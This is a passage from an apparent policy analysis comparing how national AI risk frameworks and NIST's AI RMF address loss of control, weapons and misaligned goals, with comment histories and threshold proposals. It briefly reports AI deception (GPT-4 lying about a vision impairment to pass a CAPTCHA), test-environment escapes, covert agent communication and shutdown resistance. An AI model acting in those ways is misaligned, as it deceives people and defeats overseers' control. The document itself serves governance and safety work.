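That may change. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the limits of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute, so Chinese officials can no longer treat escapes as a problem only for American companies.

### The five questions applied to China

| Question | Version 1.0 | Version 2.0 | AI RMF |
|---|---|---|---|
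| Does it name loss of control? | Yes | Yes, and in a principle | No |
| Does it define the risk? | Only by a scenario | Only by a scenario | No |
| Does it attach an action? | Emergency controls in key sectors | Human control at critical stages; emergency stops | Halt development, but for catastrophic risk in general |
| Does it set a threshold? | Registration above an unstated level | Five risk levels, in general terms | Only that the risk is "present" |
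| Does it oblige anyone to act? | No | No | No |

TC260 doesn't define AI loss of control, and Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025) found no established definition in Chinese writing, where people generally understand the term as the opposite of control. Version 3.0 helps by describing specific behaviour, since two readers would probably agree on whether a model had disabled its shutdown script.

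TC260 does much better than NIST at naming and describing loss of control. NIST gives the stronger instruction, which is to halt development rather than switch off one system, but developers must infer that it might apply to an agent that resists shutdown. TC260 also updates its text much faster. Its third version described the incidents of summer 2026 within months, while NIST has not finished its first revision of the AI RMF.

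## How much attention other frameworks give to extreme risks

India, like China, named loss of control as a risk before NIST did. In November 2025, a committee set up by India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), which list loss of control among six main categories of AI risk. Other governments differ widely in which extreme risks they name and what action they ask for.

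### Seven countries compared

Not every country has a close equivalent of the AI RMF. Britain set out its approach in a 2023 white paper and a February 2024 response to comments on it. Japan issued its AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024, and Singapore has published several model frameworks, including one on AI agents in January 2026. Canada has had a voluntary code on advanced generative AI since September 2023, and Australia published its Guidance for AI Adoption in October 2025. South Korea passed a general law, the AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026. The table dates each text because governments revise them often, and later editions may cover extreme risks more fully.

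| Country and text | Names an extreme risk? | Defines it? | Attaches an action? | Sets a threshold? | Obliges anyone to act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2024 response | Yes: misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, and AI that reduces human control | In general terms | Government tests of new models, by agreement | No | No |
| Japan, 2024 guidelines | Yes, through a G7 code: CBRN, cyberattacks, self-replication | No | Tests before and after release, for advanced AI | No | No |
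| Singapore, 2026 framework on agents | Partly: unauthorised actions by agents | By example | Limits on agents' access; human approval at checkpoints | No | No |
| South Korea, 2026 law | No, only risks in general | No | Assess and reduce risks; report the results to the government | 10²⁶ operations in training, plus other conditions | Yes |
| India, 2025 guidelines | Yes: loss of control, cyberattacks on infrastructure | No | Human review at critical points; circuit breakers; audit trails | Left to a future risk classification | No |
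| Canada, 2023 code | Only malicious use in general | No | Assess foreseeable harms; adversarial tests | No | No |
| Australia, 2025 guidance | No, only human control in general | No | People able to intervene and override | Left to each organisation | No |

South Korea is the only one of the seven with a binding threshold, which it sets at the same amount of computing that the Biden administration chose in 2023. But the law does not name the dangers that developers of models above the threshold should look for. A company could comply by assessing its model thoroughly for bias and briefly for everything else, unless officials ask for more.

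In its guidelines, Japan asks developers of advanced AI to follow a code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in October 2023. The guidelines therefore cover autonomous replication, because the code lists models that copy themselves among the risks to assess. Singapore has addressed loss of control in more depth through international work than in its advice to companies. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a research agenda by scientists from several countries, has a section on assessing that risk.

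India's committee gave the most specific advice on loss of control, which had its own subsection. It recommended that people be able to review and override AI outputs at critical decision points. Where algorithms act too fast for anyone to check, as in high-speed trading, it suggested automatic circuit breakers instead. Elsewhere it warned that advanced systems may create covert ways to communicate and collaborate, which could "cause disruptive loss of control". Eight months later, the agents that broke into Hugging Face found a way to communicate that their operator had not intended.

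The committee doesn't explain how a developer would test for covert communication, though, and its examples of risk don't include chemical or biological weapons. It wants India's future risk assessment framework to rest on "empirical evidence of harm", so the framework would be slow to cover dangers that have no record of incidents. One of the committee's seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and a lead author told DW that India favours self-regulation and voluntary measures.

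Official summaries of the guidelines can also omit loss of control. A month after the guidelines' release, a summary by India's Press Information Bureau (2025) gave bias, discrimination, unfair outcomes, exclusion and lack of transparency as examples of AI's risks. A company that read only this summary would not learn that the government also worries about losing control of AI.

### Counting risks across hundreds of documents

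Seven texts are too few to show what governments usually write about. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* classifies more than 1,000 documents from AGORA, a collection of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar texts kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). AGORA includes documents that deal directly with AI, whether or not they took effect, but mostly leaves out general laws that apply to AI.

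CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. For each of 24 risks, the model classified each document as not mentioning the risk, mentioning it briefly, or giving it "good coverage", which requires explicit measures with clear procedures, usually at least a paragraph.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) uses these classifications to study 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. The table gives its results for the risks most relevant here.

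| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Share of those mentions with good coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 261 | 38% | 27% |
| Compromise of privacy | 184 | 27% | 26% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 33% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 43% |
| Discrimination and misrepresentation | 87 | 13% | 43% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 84 | 12% | 38% |
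| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 26% |
| Multi-agent risks | 9 | 1% | 11% |

The documents mention reliability and privacy most often, but weapons and dangerous capabilities each appear in more documents than discrimination does. Documents that mention weapons are also more likely to include detailed measures than those that mention privacy. These results only partly support the common complaint that governments write about everyday harms and ignore extreme ones. The complaint is much more accurate for misaligned goals, which appear in about one document for every seven that mention reliability. Only nine documents mention risks from several AI agents interacting, and one of them covers these risks well.

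The count for weapons is high partly because 415 of the 684 documents mention national security. A defence bill would naturally discuss weapons, but it may not change how a private developer tests a chatbot. General risk frameworks such as the AI RMF are a tiny part of the collection, so they could still neglect weapons even if federal documents as a whole do not.

The categories also overlap, so adding up the rows could count one document two or three times. "Dangerous capabilities", for example, includes weapons development, deception and self-proliferation. Depending on the overlap, between 123 and 273 documents mention at least one of weapons, dangerous capabilities and misaligned goals. The equivalent range for the two categories on bias is 87 to 171. More federal documents may well mention extreme risks than bias, but the published totals aren't enough to tell. They also don't show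 how many documents mention autonomous replication, which has no category of its own.

The appendix also swaps the definitions of the weapons category and a fraud category. This is probably just an error in the printed table. If the language model used the swapped definitions, the count for weapons would be 160 instead of 112, still below the count for privacy.

### What a count of mentions misses

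Hung and colleagues caution that their method gives a narrow document the same weight as a major executive action. It also counts a bill that never reached a vote the same as a law in force. A senator who introduced five unsuccessful bills on AI and nuclear weapons would add five mentions to the total without changing anyone's duties.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the language model tends to wrongly count documents as covering a risk when they merely contain governance vocabulary. On its separate *AI Governance Map* page, the initiative withdrew one finding because the model had misinterpreted "governance failure". That category still ranks second in the federal count, with 267 documents.

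A risk can also be missed because the source text is incomplete. AGORA's copy of NIST's AI RMF, for example, omits most of Part 1, including the framework's only mention of catastrophic risks.

The omission of general laws probably has the largest effect on the comparison. Discrimination in hiring was illegal long before employers used AI, so Congress has less need to mention it in a bill on AI. No comparable older law covers an AI system that pursues goals of its own. The count may therefore understate legal protection against bias, while the low figure for misaligned goals leaves out less. The cut-off date also excludes the White House accord and the guidance on control incidents, and including them could raise the figure for misaligned goals somewhat.

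A smaller study, Franklin's *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* (2026), ranked risks differently. It scored 21 prominent instruments on 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for provisions with enforcement. Among the eight groups of risks, alignment and control had the highest average score, at 1.04. Human and societal risks averaged 0.35, and economic risks averaged 0.30.

The choice of documents explains much of the difference. Franklin selected instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI and included the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's framework scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. The scores are one person's judgements, though Franklin published the reasoning behind each. Even the top average of 1.04 means little more than a mention. Only 2% of the combinations of instrument and risk group included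 any enforcement.

### Why everyday harms dominate general frameworks

When Congress ordered the AI RMF in 2020, it asked NIST to define aspects of trustworthy AI and listed about a dozen, including privacy, fairness, bias, robustness, safety and security. The list didn't include weapons or loss of control. NIST was free to add them, but an agency usually doesn't have to explain leaving out a topic unless Congress asked for it, in which case it does.

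Existing law has the same effect, because a government that starts from the laws it has will naturally start with the harms they cover. A bank that uses AI to approve loans can break discrimination and privacy laws, so its lawyers want guidance on how to avoid that. India's committee concluded that existing laws could deal with many of AI's risks and that the country didn't need a separate AI law for now.

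Everyday harms also have known victims. A person wrongly denied a benefit by a faulty system can complain, sue or talk to a journalist, and an advocacy group can bring a hundred such people to a hearing. No AI-assisted pandemic has happened yet, so no victims can testify about one. People who work on extreme risks can offer officials tests, forecasts and near-misses, which are useful but less moving than a person who has lost their home.

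Discrimination is also easier to measure than extreme risks. US federal guidelines from 1978 gave employers a rule of thumb that discrimination may exist if one group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If hiring software invites 50 of 100 men to an interview but only 30 of 100 women, the ratio is 60%, which is low enough to call for further investigation. An employer can check this in an afternoon, while testing whether a model would resist shutdown takes specialists much longer and gives a result that is harder to trust.

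Most general frameworks are for organisations that deploy AI rather than for the few that build frontier models. A clinic can check whether triage software works equally well for its older patients and stop using it if it doesn't, but it can't find out whether the underlying model would help someone grow a virus, or retrain the model if it did. India's committee made this choice explicitly, recommending that sector regulators govern applications of AI instead of the underlying technology.

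The same reasons help explain why weapons get more attention than misaligned goals, since governments already had agencies to deal with weapons. Hung and colleagues suggest that coverage tends to be limited for harms that are technically complex or that nobody is clearly responsible for. Franklin similarly concludes that governance depends on what institutions can already do rather than on the size of the risk. Both explanations fit the pattern well, though counts of documents can't prove either.

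### The case for putting present harms first

Many researchers think the emphasis on everyday harms is right, mainly because work on those harms is more certain to help people. Biased software is already keeping people from getting jobs and homes, so a regulator who fixes it will certainly help someone, while spending the same year on AI takeover may help nobody, and the regulator may never find out whether it did. Multiplying a tiny probability by billions of deaths does not settle which risk deserves more attention if the probability is a guess, because a different guess could reverse the answer.

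The editors of *Nature* took this position in a 2023 editorial, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and calling for serious discussion of actual risks. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the editorial, quotes the passage. Some of the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* were also concerned about distraction. One pointed out that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean it is the greatest risk.

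Distraction matters because governments have limited time and expertise. A legislature may pass one major AI law in several years, and a small agency may have only a few people who understand the technology. Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, argued in October 2023 that putting hypothetical harms ahead of existing ones shifts money and legislative attention. A law's design can have the same effect. California's SB 53, for example, sets its threshold for catastrophic risk far too high to help a tenant wrongly rejected by an algorithm.

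Critics also argue that talk of catastrophe serves large AI companies. Warning that a product could end civilisation implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which can attract investors. It also draws attention to future models and away from what the company is doing now with people's data and work. If the government responds by requiring expensive licences, large companies can afford them but small competitors may not be able to. Tucker and colleagues criticise the phrase "loss of control" on similar grounds.

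The distinction between everyday and extreme harms may also be less sharp than advocates on either side assume. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk* describes an MIT-led survey of 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 categories of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes if current trends continue. Those 18 must include many that governments usually treat as everyday problems. If the experts are right, work on disinformation or unreliable systems could also prevent some disasters.

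These arguments were stronger in 2023, when critics could call loss of control science fiction. That is harder now that agents have broken out of their test environments at several companies. The certainty argument is still persuasive for the worst outcomes, which nobody has observed. The incidents also arguably support the critics' demand that companies answer for what their systems do today.

### The reply that governments can cover both

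Supporters of work on extreme risks reply that governments can address both kinds of harm, as they routinely do in other fields. An aviation regulator, for example, investigates crashes and also handles complaints about lost luggage. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that claims that one AI worry distracts from another are sometimes true, but people should generally assume they are false. Concern about one danger from AI can make people more willing to hear about another.

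Much of the practical work also overlaps. Independent testing, incident reports, whistleblower protection and a reliable way to switch a system off help against both discrimination and rogue agents. NIST's Generative AI Profile and Biden's 2023 order both dealt with discrimination and extreme risks.

The overlap is limited, and the work that doesn't overlap needs its own funding. An audit of hiring decisions can show whether a model treats job applicants fairly, but finding out whether novices can follow its biological advice takes a separate laboratory study.

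OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, California's vetoed bill on severe harms, which counts against the theory that such rules suit large firms. In November 2023, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, made the distraction argument, warning that speculative predictions could crowd out more immediate challenges. Companies can evidently find either position useful, so their support is weak evidence of which one is correct.

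### Evidence on whether one crowds out the other

The best direct test concerns public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All then rated how likely AI was to cause various outcomes, or how serious those outcomes would be.

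The headlines about extinction made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people in every group considered more likely than extinction. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in the larger third experiment. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would seem significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

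Other evidence suggests that extinction does not hold people's attention very well. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rose when the messages described nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health. Campaigners who want action on extreme risks may therefore do better if they also discuss everyday ones.

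Both studies measured what members of the public thought shortly after reading something, but the critics worry mainly about officials, money and legislative time. A survey respondent can rate two risks nine out of ten each, while a committee that uses its only hearing of the month for bioweapons can't also use it for hiring software.

Evidence about institutions is less complete. Philanthropic money did not obviously move away from present harms after extinction became a prominent topic in spring 2023. That August, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year as its 2021 grant. But this is a single grant from a foundation already committed to the cause, so it doesn't show what other funders did.

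Britain provides clearer examples of a trade-off. At the AI Safety Summit it hosted in November 2023, three of the four round tables on risk dealt mainly with extreme dangers, and one with effects on society such as threats to democracy and fairness. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would focus on the most serious risks and not on bias or freedom of speech. This doesn't necessarily mean that Britain as a whole did less about bias, because other regulators were already responsible for dealing with it.

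The US case shows that a framework can give less attention to one kind of harm without giving more to another. When the White House told NIST to cut diversity and misinformation from the AI RMF, it did not ask for anything on extreme risks, such as weapons or loss of control, in their place. Political hostility to the removed subjects explains the cuts much better than competition for attention from catastrophic risks.

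## What safety organisations asked governments to add

In 2021, before NIST had drafted any of the AI RMF, safety organisations began asking it to cover extreme risks. NIST requested comments on its general plans in July 2021, on a concept paper that December, and on two drafts in 2022. It published the comments, so anyone can compare what a group asked for with what NIST wrote next.

### A passage that came and went

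In the first of ten comments in its *Response to the request for Information*, the Future of Life Institute asked NIST to address "catastrophic or even existential risks to society". The institute wanted the framework to cover both the combined risk from unlikely but severe effects and the alignment of increasingly powerful systems. It also pointed out that small effects can add up. A recommendation algorithm that radicalised only 0.1% of a service's 100 million users would still radicalise 100,000 people.

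NIST copied much of this Future of Life Institute comment almost word for word. Its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021) refers to "costly outcomes or catastrophic risks to society" and repeats both parts of the request, but leaves out the word "existential". A month later, the institute's *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022) praised the "sensible inclusion" of this language.

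NIST dropped the passage from its first draft in March 2022, and in April three groups asked NIST to restore it. Schuett and Anderljung (2022) wrote *Comments on the Initial Draft of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit in Oxford, and called catastrophic risk the most important omission. *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) suggested inserting the whole passage into the section on challenges. The Future of Life Institute also wanted it restored.

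In June, Chaudhari made a similar case in the Foundation for American Innovation's *NIST's Artificial Intelligence Framework Should Address Low-Probability, High-Impact Risks* (2022). Chaudhari argued that COVID-19 had shown the danger of not preparing for unlikely disasters, and that NIST should therefore make such risks central to its framework. Chaudhari's examples included autonomous weapons that target civilians and cyberattacks on AI that supports decisions in energy or healthcare. Chaudhari asked for more emphasis but didn't propose any wording, so it's hard to tell whether NIST did what Chaudhari asked.

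NIST never restored the passage. In its second draft, of August 2022, it left out the sentence on alignment and noted only that the effects of AI can be short- or long-term, likely or unlikely, local or systemic, and minor or severe. This wording probably comes from the Future of Life Institute's 2021 comment, which had singled out effects that were "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact". NIST added the opposite of each term, so its wording covers every kind of risk and no longer warns about the kind the institute had singled out.

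### The instruction to stop

The second draft also introduced the instruction to stop development and deployment when "catastrophic risks are present". Several groups had asked for something similar. Researchers at UC Berkeley (2021) wanted NIST to encourage organisations to consider entirely avoiding AI systems that pose unacceptable risks to rights, values or safety. The Future of Life Institute asked in January and April 2022 for clear guidance on when to stop. But NIST had already written in its concept paper that an organisation might decide "to stop development or to refrain from deployment", so the idea was at least partly NIST's own.

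NIST gave the instruction but did not list any applications or development practices that are unacceptable whatever a company does to reduce their risk. The Future of Life Institute had suggested such a list in January 2022. The technologies that concerned the Institute included physical and cyber weapons, AI-powered viruses, and AI that repeatedly improves itself.

NIST also left "catastrophic" undefined, although commenters had suggested two definitions. The UC Berkeley researchers cited one from 2021 that covers serious events on a global scale, such as those causing millions of deaths or trillions of dollars in losses. In April 2022, both GovAI and the Berkeley group pointed out that NIST's own guide to assessing computer security risks, SP 800-30, describes a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect". That description would not have helped much, because a major financial loss or a single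 death can meet it, whereas the 2021 definition would at least have distinguished a pandemic from a factory accident.

UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022) and a submission from Daniel Eth both asked NIST to keep the second draft's instruction to stop. NIST kept it, with the changes in wording described earlier. The Federation of American Scientists commended NIST for acknowledging that current methods of measuring AI risk were inadequate, while Chris McClean of Avanade (2022) called part of the explanation "convoluted". NIST cut the sentence the Federation had praised, but kept a section on the difficulties of measurement.

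### Small edits and large requests

The Berkeley researchers had more success with small edits. Where the second draft mentioned "unexpected or adversarial use" of a model, they suggested "use (or abuse/misuse)", and NIST published "use (or abuse or misuse)". GovAI had asked for a much larger change, a separate entry on misuse and abuse among the characteristics NIST used to classify risks, but NIST did not make it.

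The Berkeley group also noticed that the second draft called for organisations to show that a "deployed product" was safe, which could imply testing it only after release. The final text refers to the system "to be deployed".

NIST partly accepted another of the group's objections. The first draft had covered measurement and planned responses for every risk an organisation identified, but the second limited both to the "most significant risks". In version 1.0, measurement starts with the most significant risks, but only high-priority risks need a planned response. A company that gave an unlikely catastrophe a low priority would therefore not have to plan for it.

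### Requests from industry and civil rights groups

Industry groups also suggested wording to NIST. In its September 2022 *ITI Response to NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, the Information Technology Industry Council asked for a sentence on the "current lack of industry consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods", and version 1.0 of the framework contains that phrase.

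The council, which represents large technology companies, also wanted NIST to clarify that being unable to measure a risk doesn't imply "high or infinite risk". It added that missing data should not justify halting all development. NIST wrote instead that being unable to measure a risk does not imply "either a high or low risk", and left out the point about halting development. This is better for safety than the council's wording, which warned only against overestimating the risk.

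Another of the council's requests had a worse effect. It repeatedly asked NIST to distinguish AI systems that affect people from those that don't, such as software that analyses weather data and passes the results to other machines. The council was almost certainly thinking of weather sensors and factory defects, but the distinction in version 1.0 would also give a low initial priority to an agent that maintains servers.

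The council agreed with safety organisations on some points. It asked NIST for criteria to help organisations judge how risky a use is, and for more attention to foreseeable unintended uses. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) preferred to let organisations set their own thresholds.

Amazon Web Services argued that the cost of measuring characteristics such as reliability may not be justified for low-risk uses of AI. It also objected to the "alarmist tone" of a passage on bias, in which NIST wrote that AI could spread harm far faster and more widely than traditional discrimination. NIST softened the comparison but still warned about speed and scale. At the company's request, NIST also matched its definition of safety to an international standard, which meant removing a reference to "physical or psychological harm".

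The ACLU (2022), a civil rights organisation, wanted NIST to put more weight on civil rights and give affected communities more than a "consultative" role. In the final text, organisations still only consult these communities. The request competed with extreme risks for space in the text, but the two concerns were compatible, since outsiders with real power over a release could also object to a catastrophic risk.

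| Who asked | Request | Result in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, GovAI, Berkeley | Restore the passage on catastrophic risk and alignment | No, but a new instruction to stop |
| Future of Life Institute | List unacceptable applications | No |
| Schuett and Anderljung | Add misuse and abuse as a characteristic | No |
| UC Berkeley | Mention abuse and misuse under security | Yes, almost word for word |
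| Schuett and Anderljung | Promise updates, for example every two years | No; formal review by 2028 |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Clarify that an unmeasured risk is not necessarily high | Yes, but not necessarily low either |
| Information Technology Industry Council | Treat systems that don't affect people differently | Yes |
| Amazon Web Services | Use the international definition of safety | Yes |
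| ACLU | Give affected communities more than consultation | No |

The table covers only a selection of requests, so it can't show which side won more often. But the successful requests in the table were mostly for small changes that NIST could make without covering a new subject.

### How much influence the groups had

Distinctive wording is the best evidence that NIST used a submission. By that test, the Future of Life Institute shaped the concept paper, and the Berkeley researchers and the Information Technology Industry Council shaped parts of the final text. Similar ideas are weaker evidence. In 2021, Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute asked NIST to define risk as probability multiplied by consequence and include consequences for society. NIST's definition is close to this, but engineers and public health officials already used the formula, so NIST might well have chosen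 it without his submission.

Counting similar requests can also mislead, because the groups were not fully independent and five similar letters may represent fewer than five independent judgements. In spring 2022, Barrett responded to an online appeal for comments on the framework by offering to discuss drafts with anyone working on AI safety or governance. The previous year, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley researchers had both asked NIST to assess a system's "generality", or the range of tasks it can handle. Chaudhari's article summarised an anonymous comment to NIST, so readers of the published comments could not tell who had sent it. Working together is not improper, and companies do the same through trade associations.

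The timing still suggests that the safety groups made a difference. NIST's first draft did not contain the word "catastrophic". Three groups objected, and the next draft included it. The groups seem to have persuaded NIST to mention catastrophic risk but not to explain how organisations should manage it. Barrett and colleagues wrote their own detailed guidance.

### Testing for catastrophic misuse

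In December 2023, NIST asked for advice on its tasks under Biden's Executive Order 14110. This time it sought guidance on powerful models in particular, so safety organisations could make more specific requests. *Response to the NIST RFI on Auditing, Evaluating, and Red-Teaming AI Systems* (Ee, Kraprayoon and colleagues, 2024) made seven recommendations on behalf of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

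Safety organisations wanted NIST to recommend threat modelling, in which developers work out step by step how an AI system could contribute to a catastrophe. Developers would use the results to decide which dangers to test for first. For the worst kinds of misuse, IAPS recommended "adversary simulation", in which experts play determined, well-resourced attackers, potentially for weeks or months.

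IAPS cited an exercise by the research organisation RAND in which fourteen three-person teams planned biological attacks. Some teams could use one of two language models, while a control group had only the internet. Eight specialists in security and biology assessed the plans. Such exercises are expensive, so IAPS suggested reserving them for threats that could plausibly be catastrophic.

IAPS also asked NIST to recommend incident response plans, with thresholds for acting on CBRN, cyber and autonomy risks. The plans would include the option of withdrawing a model altogether, and developers would share them with the relevant US agencies. IAPS also asked for several safeguards that would not all fail for the same reason. As an example of such a failure, it cited the Fukushima nuclear plant, where one tsunami knocked out external power lines, emergency generators and several backup batteries.

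NIST's Generative AI Profile of July 2024 matches part of this advice. It suggests a test plan and response policy for CBRN and cyber capabilities but omits autonomy, the third risk on the IAPS list. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, had asked for a separate category on misalignment in its June 2024 *Comments on NIST AI RMF*, but NIST did not add one.

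The draft guidance on misuse, AI 800-1, came closer to what IAPS wanted because it included advice on possible attackers and their resources. It is hard to credit IAPS with this, because Biden had already ordered NIST to write guidelines on red-teaming, and his order named CBRN and cyber risks. But the order also named the evasion of human control, so it does not fully explain why NIST left autonomy out of the Profile.

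### The Action Plan and the pending revision

The White House asked for public comments on its AI Action Plan in February 2025 and received more than 10,000. The Future of Life Institute called for compulsory off-switches and a moratorium on AI systems that could escape human control. Anthropic asked the government to keep testing models for national security risks. OpenAI wanted relief from state AI laws for companies that voluntarily worked with the federal government.

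The Action Plan included national security testing and research on control, but not compulsory off-switches or a moratorium. Anthropic's request was easier to grant because it largely meant continuing work that NIST's testing centre was already doing.

In January 2026, that centre, then called CAISI, asked for comments on how to secure AI agents. Its request covered attacks by outsiders and agents that pursue misaligned goals without being attacked. Less than two years earlier, NIST had left misalignment out of the Profile's list of risks.

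NIST's revision of the AI RMF gives safety organisations another chance to ask for changes. The notice of the revision did not include a draft or a deadline for comments. Most of the organisations' successful requests in 2022 were edits to a published draft, so they will probably have less influence if NIST releases the new version without publishing a draft first.

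## Extending a general framework to extreme risks

Anyone can publish additional guidance for the AI RMF, so safety researchers don't have to wait for NIST to revise it. The Berkeley group that commented on NIST's drafts has published such guidance since 2022. The group keeps NIST's four functions and numbered outcomes and adds advice on extreme risks under the relevant outcomes, so a company that already uses the AI RMF can adopt the advice without replacing its procedures.

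### Looking for misuse and catastrophe

Barrett and colleagues began their *Actionable Guidance* while NIST was still drafting the framework. They assumed NIST might lack the resources to write detailed advice on catastrophes, so they drafted short pieces that it could insert into the framework. Each piece had to be usable for about ten years without imposing unreasonable costs. They left harder topics for later, including how to measure whether a system's goals match its designers' intentions. As a result, the guidance is more complete on misuse than on loss of control.

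The method for handling misuse comes from cybersecurity. A "misuse case" describes how somebody could do harm with a system, deliberately or by accident. The maker of a model that designs medicines, for example, would list the design of poisons. Developers should look for misuse cases at every major stage, from planning to retirement, and revisit the list at least once a year. For each case, they note whether an attacker would be attacking the AI system or using it to attack someone else, then decide which uses to forbid and which need safeguards. Searching for misuse cases fills a gap in the AI RMF, which calls only for estimates of impacts that organisations have already identified.

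The guidance also puts catastrophes within the scope of ordinary impact assessments. Assessors should look for scenarios with serious consequences for society, not just the most likely ones, and should keep those whose probability they can't measure. They should also consider looking beyond the next year. A system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year may seem fairly safe in a one-year assessment, but over 50 years the chance is almost 5%.

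Barrett and colleagues adapted the five-level scale in NIST's guide to computer security risks, SP 800-30, to rate the size of an impact. They changed "Nation" to "Nation or society as a whole" and added factors that could make the consequences for society severe or catastrophic. These include failures that hit several essential services at once, bias across a large part of the population, badly specified goals, and a model's ability to improve its own algorithms.

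The scale separates the worst cases poorly. Several severe effects are enough for a "very high" rating, so a fire that killed three people and a pandemic that killed three million could both receive it. For the most general models, Barrett and colleagues suggest also estimating the number of deaths, which would show that the pandemic was a million times deadlier.

### The Berkeley profile

The 2022 guidance recommended that NIST write a profile for general-purpose AI, but the Berkeley group ended up writing one itself. The latest version seems to be 1.1, *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025). It is mainly for developers of the largest models, including models that a company plans to use only internally. It excludes small, specialised systems, so most of the cost would fall on a few companies.

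The profile marks 11 of the AI RMF's outcomes as high priority and treats its advice on them as the minimum.

| Outcome | Main addition in the Berkeley profile |
|---|---|
| Govern 2.1 | The original developer does the risk work it is best placed to do |
| Govern 4.2 | Report risk factors to users, regulators and affected communities, as appropriate |
| Map 1.1 | List foreseeable misuse, including help with weapons |
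| Map 1.5 | Set thresholds for unacceptable risk |
| Map 5.1 | Look for factors that could lead to catastrophe |
| Measure 1.1 | Have red teams test for dangerous capabilities |
| Measure 3.2 | Track serious risks even if nobody can measure them yet |
| Manage 1.1 | Review the other steps before each major investment or release |
| Manage 1.3 | Increase computing power gradually and test each time |
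| Manage 2.3 | Prepare to respond to unexpected risks and shut systems down |
| Manage 2.4 | Release models in stages and consider emergency shutdown procedures |

The profile covers dangers that the AI RMF leaves out. Its factors for catastrophic harm include deception, loss of control, and help with CBRN weapons. Its example of loss of control is a model that can escape a closed test environment and replicate on another computer. Under the profile, red teams should test frontier models for several of these abilities, including self-replication.

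Barrett and colleagues cite an early test of deception on an unreleased version of GPT-4. Testers gave the model the goal of gaining power and told it to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that keeps automated programs off websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment, although nobody had specifically told it to lie.

The profile also advises on how to conduct such tests. Experts may need more than 100 hours with a model to understand its abilities in one field. They should test it before and after fine-tuning (additional training for particular tasks or behaviour), which can introduce new problems. If the developer plans to publish the weights, testers should also check whether outsiders could remove the safeguards through further training.

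The most concrete advice is for developers to increase the computing power used in training no more than threefold between tests, so that they can notice a dangerous ability while it is still weak. A company that wanted to use 100 times as much computing power as before would need five steps, with four chances to stop before reaching full size.

Barrett and colleagues repeat NIST's instruction to stop when "catastrophic risks are present" and make it somewhat more precise by saying that a developer's thresholds should rule out any "substantial probability" of a catastrophe that its safeguards don't adequately address. For example, a company could decide not to develop or deploy an agent that could cause serious harm and has a substantial chance of departing from human intentions in ways nobody can adequately prevent or detect. This avoids the absurd reading of NIST's text in which a one-in-a-billion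 chance of catastrophe would halt a project, but companies could still disagree about whether 1% is "substantial".

The profile is weaker on measuring loss of control, leaving most guidance on agents and on measuring misaligned goals to later versions. It does recommend closed test environments and limited internet access for agents with hazardous capabilities. This was good advice, but the Hugging Face break-in 18 months later showed that it was not enough. In February 2026, members of the group published a separate 67-page profile on agents, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026).

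### How to set an intolerable-risk threshold

Raman and colleagues, who all worked on the Berkeley profile too, address the question that "substantial probability" leaves open. They published their recommendations in February 2025, after 16 companies promised at the Seoul summit to define thresholds for intolerable risk and 27 countries and the EU announced similar plans.

Under this approach, a developer or government identifies a type of harm, then estimates how severe it could be and how much an AI model raises its likelihood compared with a suitable base case. It then decides which combinations of likelihood and severity are intolerable. People outside the company should take part in that decision, and the final limit should leave a margin for error.

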